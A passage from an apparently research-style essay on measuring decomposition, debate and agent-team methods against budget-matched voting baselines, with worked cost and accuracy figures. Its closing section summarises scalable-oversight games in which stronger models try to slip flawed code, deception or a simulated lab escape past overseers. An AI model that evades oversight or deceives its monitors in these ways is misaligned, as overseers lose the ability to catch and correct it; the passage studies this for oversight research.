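| The same debate, with messages taken from other questions | 34,819 | 24.8 |

At almost equal cost, debate beat the vote by 17 points. This result alone is weak evidence that communication among isolated workers is far better than voting, because guessing would have scored 25% and irrelevant messages worked better than real ones. The voters did so badly because each had been shown evidence for the wrong candidate, so more votes confirmed the mistake. The debaters seldom supplied the missing information. All five mentioned all their own criteria in only 6% of the questions.

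These results come from one small model on an artificial task, and a tree with well-chosen sub-questions might have drawn out the missing criteria. Still, the table shows why an equal-cost vote can't be the only comparison. The score for guessing shows that the vote did worse than chance, and the call with all the evidence shows that the question was easy for a worker who could see that evidence.

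### Paying for reasoning that people can check

A defender of decomposition can object that equal cost is the wrong test. A supervisor may want a tree because she can inspect each step, whereas a vote of 16 opaque answers gives her nothing to inspect, even if it is right more often. EleutherAI's experiment shows this benefit on a small scale, because the written steps made it possible to count errors within an answer. At the first level of nesting, 34% of the steps were wrong, compared with 80% at the third. The direct answers could only be scored as right or wrong. Also, in Christiano's scheme a model learns to imitate the tree, so the developer runs trees during training and not for every later answer.

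This is a good reason to use more tokens, but the experimenter should still report how many more, by comparing the tree with the baseline that matches its accuracy using the fewest tokens. Suppose the tree uses 80,000 tokens per question and gets 73% right. If a vote of three 5,000-token attempts is equally accurate, it uses only 15,000 tokens, so the checkable steps take an extra 65,000 tokens per question. If no baseline within the experimenter's compute budget reaches 73%, the supervisor gets the steps without using extra tokens.

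The experimenter also has to show that people can use the steps to find mistakes. She could plant errors in some trees and in some long single attempts, give checkers the same time with each, and count how many errors they find. The checkers' time counts toward the total. Reading all 40 nodes at 90 seconds each takes another hour. A checker who reads four nodes at random needs only six minutes, but has a 90% chance of missing a fatal mistake that appears in just one node.

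## Measuring how accuracy changes with budget

An experiment should report a curve of accuracy against budget, because accuracy at a single budget can't show whether answers improve with more work. Suppose two trees each answer 73% of questions correctly with 40 nodes. One also scores 73% with 13 nodes and with 121, while the other scores 60% with 13 nodes and 80% with 121. Only the second tree supports the claim behind f(x, n) in factored cognition, which is that answers keep improving as n grows. Ought wanted people to be able to buy a better answer by paying for more hours of work. It also asked how anyone could be confident that adding workers would not stop helping at some point, or even hurt.

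### Four ways to spend more

Consider a tree with two levels below the root and three sub-questions per node. It has 13 nodes and takes about 20 minutes of work at 90 seconds per node. An experimenter can roughly triple the work in four ways (the figures leave out return visits to combine answers):

| Change | Nodes | Visits | Total work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a third level | 40 | 40 | 60 minutes |
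| Ask six sub-questions per node | 43 | 43 | 65 minutes |
| Give each node to three workers | 13 | 39 | 59 minutes |
| Allow 270 seconds per visit | 13 | 13 | 59 minutes |

The meaning of a higher score depends on how the extra budget was spent. If it added a third level, dividing the question further helped. If it put three workers on each node, individual workers' mistakes were probably causing wrong answers in the smaller tree. If it paid for longer visits, the workers may have done better only because they were less bounded, and with long enough visits they would not be bounded at all. More time or text per node relaxes the limit that the experiment is meant to test, so those results belong on a separate curve.

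Adding sub-questions can also relax the reading limit, because the worker who combines the answers has to read them all. With an 80-character question and 120 characters for each sub-question and its answer, three sub-questions need a limit of 440 characters and six need 800. To use six and stay at 440, the experimenter would have to cut each sub-question and its answer to 60 characters in total. Under a strict text limit, the experimenter can freely increase only the depth and the number of workers per node.

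### A baseline at every budget

The simplest design varies tree depth and the number of workers per node separately. With three sub-questions per node, trees of depth 1, 2 and 3 have 4, 13 and 40 nodes. The experimenter runs all three on the same root questions and compares each with a vote of 4, 13 or 40 bounded workers who answer the root question directly. She then holds depth at 2 and varies the number of workers per node. At least one condition should change both, because extra workers may add little in a small tree and a lot in a deep one, where more nodes can go wrong.

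The baseline curve needs only 40 direct answers per question, because a program can estimate the accuracy of smaller votes by repeatedly drawing 4 or 13 of those answers at random and averaging the results. The three trees and the votes together then take 97 visits per question. At 90 seconds a visit, 100 questions take about 240 hours, which is affordable with language models but expensive with people.

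The baseline has to extend at least as far as the tree's budget. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi built a voting curve from 16 answers per question, but his debate among five models on exam questions used as much budget as 22 answers. When he extended the curve to 24 answers, debate's estimated deficit against voting grew from 1.5 to 2.6 points.

Extrapolation caused larger errors in his test with split evidence, where debate's budget was equivalent to 30 calls but voting had originally been measured only up to five. One way of fitting and extending the voting curve put debate 7.3 points ahead, and another put it 3.5 points ahead, with an interval that included zero. Both methods assumed that more votes never reduce accuracy, but voting accuracy fell from 7.7% with five calls to 1.0% with 30, so debate's measured lead was 17 points.

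### Varying the size of each piece

Experimenters can plot a second kind of curve by keeping the total work fixed and varying how finely they divide it. For the programming relay, this curve can show how the slowdown from splitting a problem into short turns depends on turn length, which is an open question.

Suppose a problem needs 60 minutes of new work, and every player spends six minutes reading the notes and writing new ones. The table counts the last turn in full.

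| Length of a turn | New work per turn | Turns needed | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 1 minute | 60 | 420 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 4 minutes | 15 | 150 minutes |
| 20 minutes | 14 minutes | 5 | 100 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 24 minutes | 3 | 90 minutes |

If h is the time lost per turn and L is the length of a turn, the work takes about

**slowdown = L / (L − h)**

times as long as it would without interruptions. Doubling the turn from 10 to 20 minutes saves 50 minutes, but going from 20 to 30 saves only 10. At six minutes or less, no amount of labour solves the problem. On these assumptions, the average of seven turns per problem in Ought's relay would have produced only 28 minutes of new work.

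The time lost per turn may also grow as notes accumulate. If it starts at six minutes and rises by 15 seconds with every turn, players with ten-minute turns have no time left for new work after the 16th turn. Together they do 34 minutes of new work, however many people join. With 20-minute turns, five players still finish. An experimenter who tried only ten-minute turns would see progress stop and might conclude that the problem can't be divided, when the turns were too short. She should test at least three turn lengths and record how long people spend reading.

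To compare accuracy with total time held fixed, a researcher could give each problem 300 minutes, divided into 60 turns of 5 minutes, 30 of 10, 15 of 20 or 10 of 30. The success rate at each length shows how short the turns can be before the method stops working.

In the relay example longer turns are always better, but language models can get worse as their context fills up. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, modelled this trade-off for a task that consists of a chain of steps. Each handover to a fresh agent multiplies the chance of success by e⁻ʰ, where h now measures lost reliability instead of lost minutes. Each step an agent has already done makes its next step slightly less reliable, by a factor of e⁻ᵃ. If an agent does m steps, the handover costs h/m per step and the growing context costs about am/2. The sum is smallest at

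**m = √(2h / a)**

In their example, an agent reconciles a ledger with h = 0.02 and a = 0.002, so each handover reduces the chance of success by about 2%. The best piece size is then four or five transactions. If context did no harm, a would be zero and one agent should do the whole ledger.

They then tested the model on an actual ledger task. Using runs of a single agent and a separate measurement of the loss from a handover, they predicted that agents handling five steps each would overtake a single agent at a depth of 10 steps. The divided system had a higher success rate than the single agent at all three depths tested (20, 50 and 100 steps), and its success rate was always within 9 percentage points of the prediction. They did not test depths below 20, so the predicted crossover at 10 is unconfirmed.

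Both systems had the same thinking budget per step, so extra reasoning does not explain the gain. But each agent knew the task and received a summary of earlier work. Anchan and Sen also point out that a single agent could get the same benefit by clearing its own context. The test is good evidence that short contexts help, but it provides little evidence about workers who can't see the whole problem.

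Piece size also affects the cost of voting. Meyerson and colleagues calculated what their million-move puzzle would cost if each call produced m moves instead of one. Two votes agree only if every move matches, so the cost of a usable vote rises in proportion to 1/pᵐ⁻¹, where p is the chance of getting one move right. With p = 99.9%, pieces of 1,000 moves cost about 2.7 times as much per move as single moves, and pieces of 10,000 moves cost about 22,000 times as much. They ran only single-move pieces, so the figures for larger pieces are calculated rather than measured.

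When all workers attempt the same question, choosing the piece size means choosing between a few strong workers and many weak ones. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) treats this as dividing a fixed budget B among workers that each receive x. Suppose the workers estimate a quantity independently and the variance of one estimate is proportional to x⁻ᶜ. Averaging B/x estimates then gives a variance proportional to x¹⁻ᶜ/B. Fewer, stronger workers do better if c is above 1, and more, weaker workers do better if c is below 1. An experimenter can estimate c from single workers before building any tree.

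### Slope, plateau and crossing

The slope of accuracy against budget shows how much accuracy the next hour of work adds. Since each added level of the tree multiplies the number of nodes, the slope is easiest to read as points gained per doubling of the budget. If accuracy rises six points when a tree grows from 13 nodes to 40, a little over one and a half doublings, the slope is almost four points per doubling.

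Accuracy can stop rising with budget for several reasons. The tree may already match the unbounded worker's accuracy, leaving nothing to gain. The workers may all make the same mistake, which adding more workers can't fix, or handovers may be using up the extra time. Comparing the tree's score with the unbounded worker's score identifies the first case, and the node logs help identify the other two.

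Plateaus in the baseline are just as useful. Anchan and Sen show that the failure rate of a very large vote approaches the share of questions on which a worker is more likely to be wrong than right. For example, a bounded worker might score 55% on yes-or-no questions because she has a 75% chance of answering correctly on 60% of them and a 25% chance on the rest. A vote of 40 such workers gets about 60% right, and a vote of 4,000 does no better. If a tree scores 73% where the vote has levelled off at 60%, the vote's limited budget can't explain the gap. This is the clearest way for a budget curve to separate the effect of decomposition from that of extra computation, at least when the extra computation goes into more votes.

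In Tran and Kiela's comparison of one model with several teams, the sequential team was more accurate at a cap of 100 reasoning tokens, but the single model led by 39.0% to 37.6% at 500 tokens and stayed ahead at the larger caps. An experimenter who had tested only the smallest cap would have recommended the team, even though models hardly reason at all with so few tokens.

Their results are also a reason to plot accuracy against the budget that workers used, not the budget they were allowed. When the cap rose from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens, the team with parallel subtasks gained 3.0 points and the single model gained 0.8, which narrowed the gap to 2.7. If both trends continued, the team would catch up at a cap of about 170,000 tokens. That forecast is mistaken because Qwen3 had used only a fraction of the 10,000 tokens it was allowed, so a higher cap would probably not have made it think much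 longer.

A decomposed system's accuracy may rise with budget but never reach the single-agent baseline. In *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling in Local Computer-Use Agents* (2026), splitting the work into two stages lowered performance. Generating more candidate plans recovered part of the loss, but single agents remained more accurate and used far fewer tokens.

The experimenter can show the uncertainty in where the two curves cross by resampling the questions. She draws 100 questions at random from her 100, allowing repeats, recalculates both curves, and does this a thousand times. If the crossings range from 10 to 80 nodes, she should report that range.

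### Three ways to get the wrong curve

**Fitting a trend to a few depths.** If trees score 60%, 66% and 69% at depths 1, 2 and 3, a straight line fits all three scores to within a point and predicts 83% at depth 6, where a tree has 1,093 nodes. A curve whose gains halve with every level fits the scores exactly but never exceeds 72%. With 100 questions per depth, each score has a standard error of nearly 5 points, so the true accuracy could be 65% at every depth.

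In their study of agent teams, Kim and colleagues fitted such a trend to the number of reasoning turns T used by teams of n agents:

**T = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)¹·⁷²⁴**

The formula has three constants and is based on teams of one to four agents. It accounts for 97% of the variation in the average number of turns. For three agents it gives about 24 turns, but the measured average was 11.4 for agents that didn't communicate and 26.1 for agents that debated. Kim and colleagues extrapolated the formula to 157 turns for ten agents and concluded that, with a fixed budget, teams of more than three or four leave each agent too little capacity to reason. But when they varied team size directly, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents.

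Reporting only the finished trees can make larger trees look more accurate than they are, because large trees are less likely to finish and those that finish tend to have easier questions. Suppose that half of 100 questions are easy and half are hard, and that trees of any depth get 90% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones right. At depth 1 every tree finishes and the score is 70%. At depth 3 only the trees for 40 easy questions and 10 hard ones finish, and 41 of those 50 are right. The reported score rises to 82%, although depth made no difference to accuracy.

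In Ought's definition, f must return a solution after at most n calls, so a tree still running after n calls has failed at that budget. Under this rule, accuracy at depth 3 is 41%. A fairer design has the root worker give her best answer when the budget runs out, using whatever has come back by then. Either way, researchers should report the share of trees that finished beside the accuracy at each depth.

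Reporting the score of whichever budget did best tends to overstate its accuracy. If the true accuracy is 65% at six budgets, and each is tested on its own 100 questions, the highest score will average about 71%. The experimenter can instead choose the budget on half of the questions and report its score on the other half. She has to treat the baseline the same way, because picking its best point from the same data inflates its score too. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi used split samples like this as one check on his voting curves.

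### Measurements from agent teams

Kim and colleagues tested two Gemini models with 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 agents. Both improved at first as agents were added, but Gemini 2.0 Flash declined after seven. The stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro peaked earlier when its agents debated, and gained little beyond five agents when a coordinator directed them. The paper plots the single-agent score as a flat line, which is a fair baseline only if every team had the same total budget. Across the wider study, teams took 1.6 to 6.2 times as many turns as single agents, so we can't tell from these curves how much of the benefit came from teamwork and how much from extra computation.

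The kind of task mattered more than the number of agents. Teams with a coordinator did far better than single agents on financial research, but every kind of team did far worse on the Minecraft tasks. Every kind of team also did slightly worse on software repairs, where single agents already solved 52.2%.

Kim and colleagues suggest that teams stop helping once a single agent's accuracy exceeds about 45%. This is plausible because a strong baseline leaves less to gain, but the evidence is limited. On command-line tasks, single agents were below that threshold, solving 34.4%, yet teams with a coordinator solved only 27.8%. The statistical term behind the threshold was also no longer significant when the analysis accounted for correlation between results from the same benchmark.

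*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) measured only token use. It reports that tokens per agent were lowest with about eight agents on software development tasks, but total tokens kept rising as agents were added. The minimum therefore does not show that eight agents give the best result or use the fewest tokens overall.

*Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (Lee, Yen and colleagues, 2026) provides the best measurements of the effect of extra computation without decomposition. The researchers ran the same agent up to eight times on whole search and research tasks, then had another agent look through the records of those runs and write a final answer. With eight runs, average scores for three models rose by 13.3 to 17.9 points over a single run. The final agent added only 5.7% to the cost.

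The method of combining the runs made a large difference. On BrowseComp, a set of difficult web-search questions, GLM-4.7-Flash solved 27.4% with one run. A majority vote over eight runs solved 32.7%, and the agent that read the records solved 56.0%. At least one of the eight runs had the right answer on 59% of the questions, so the vote missed almost half of the correct answers that the runs had found. A decomposition tree that scored 45% on these questions would beat the vote but lose to the agent reading eight undivided attempts. Experiments on open-ended questions need a baseline with an agent that reads the records, because a program can't count votes when no two answers have the same wording.

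### Measurements of the capability gap

Oversight researchers also need to know how success changes as the supervised system gets stronger. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* measures this with games between an overseer and an opponent that tries to get past it. It rates the models with Elo scores, as in chess, where a player rated 400 points below their opponent wins about one game in 11. Each model has a general rating and a separate rating for each role.

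Skill at a game was expected to stay flat below some minimum general ability, then rise, and then level off once a model plays as well as anyone can. Programs that models wrote for a simple counting game roughly followed this pattern. In the oversight games, the slopes varied. In debate, overseers improved with general ability, while the debaters' success stayed constant. In a game about hidden flaws in code, attackers improved faster than the models that inspected the code, but only because stronger attackers more often produced a flaw that worked. Working flaws from stronger models were no harder to spot than those from weaker ones, although the slope alone would have suggested that attackers were getting better at deception.

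The researchers used the fitted ratings to calculate how often oversight would succeed against a system rated 400 points above the overseer. The success rates were 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for the party game Mafia, 10.0% for flawed code and 9.4% for a simulated escape from a laboratory.

The calculation allows for intermediate steps, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. More steps make each contest more even, but all of them must succeed. Suppose the target system is 500 points stronger than the first overseer, and overseers beat an equally strong opponent 76% of the time. Oversight then succeeds 15% of the time with one step, 18% with two, 16% with three and 14% with four. Here too, a larger budget raises the success rate up to a point and then lowers it.

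None of these games involves a decomposition tree, so they can't show whether dividing the overseer's work would help. A decomposition experiment could test this by plotting accuracy against tree size for malicious experts of several strengths. If a stronger expert only shifts the curve to the right, the supervisor can compensate with more work, but if it lowers the plateau, a bigger budget won't make up for the loss.
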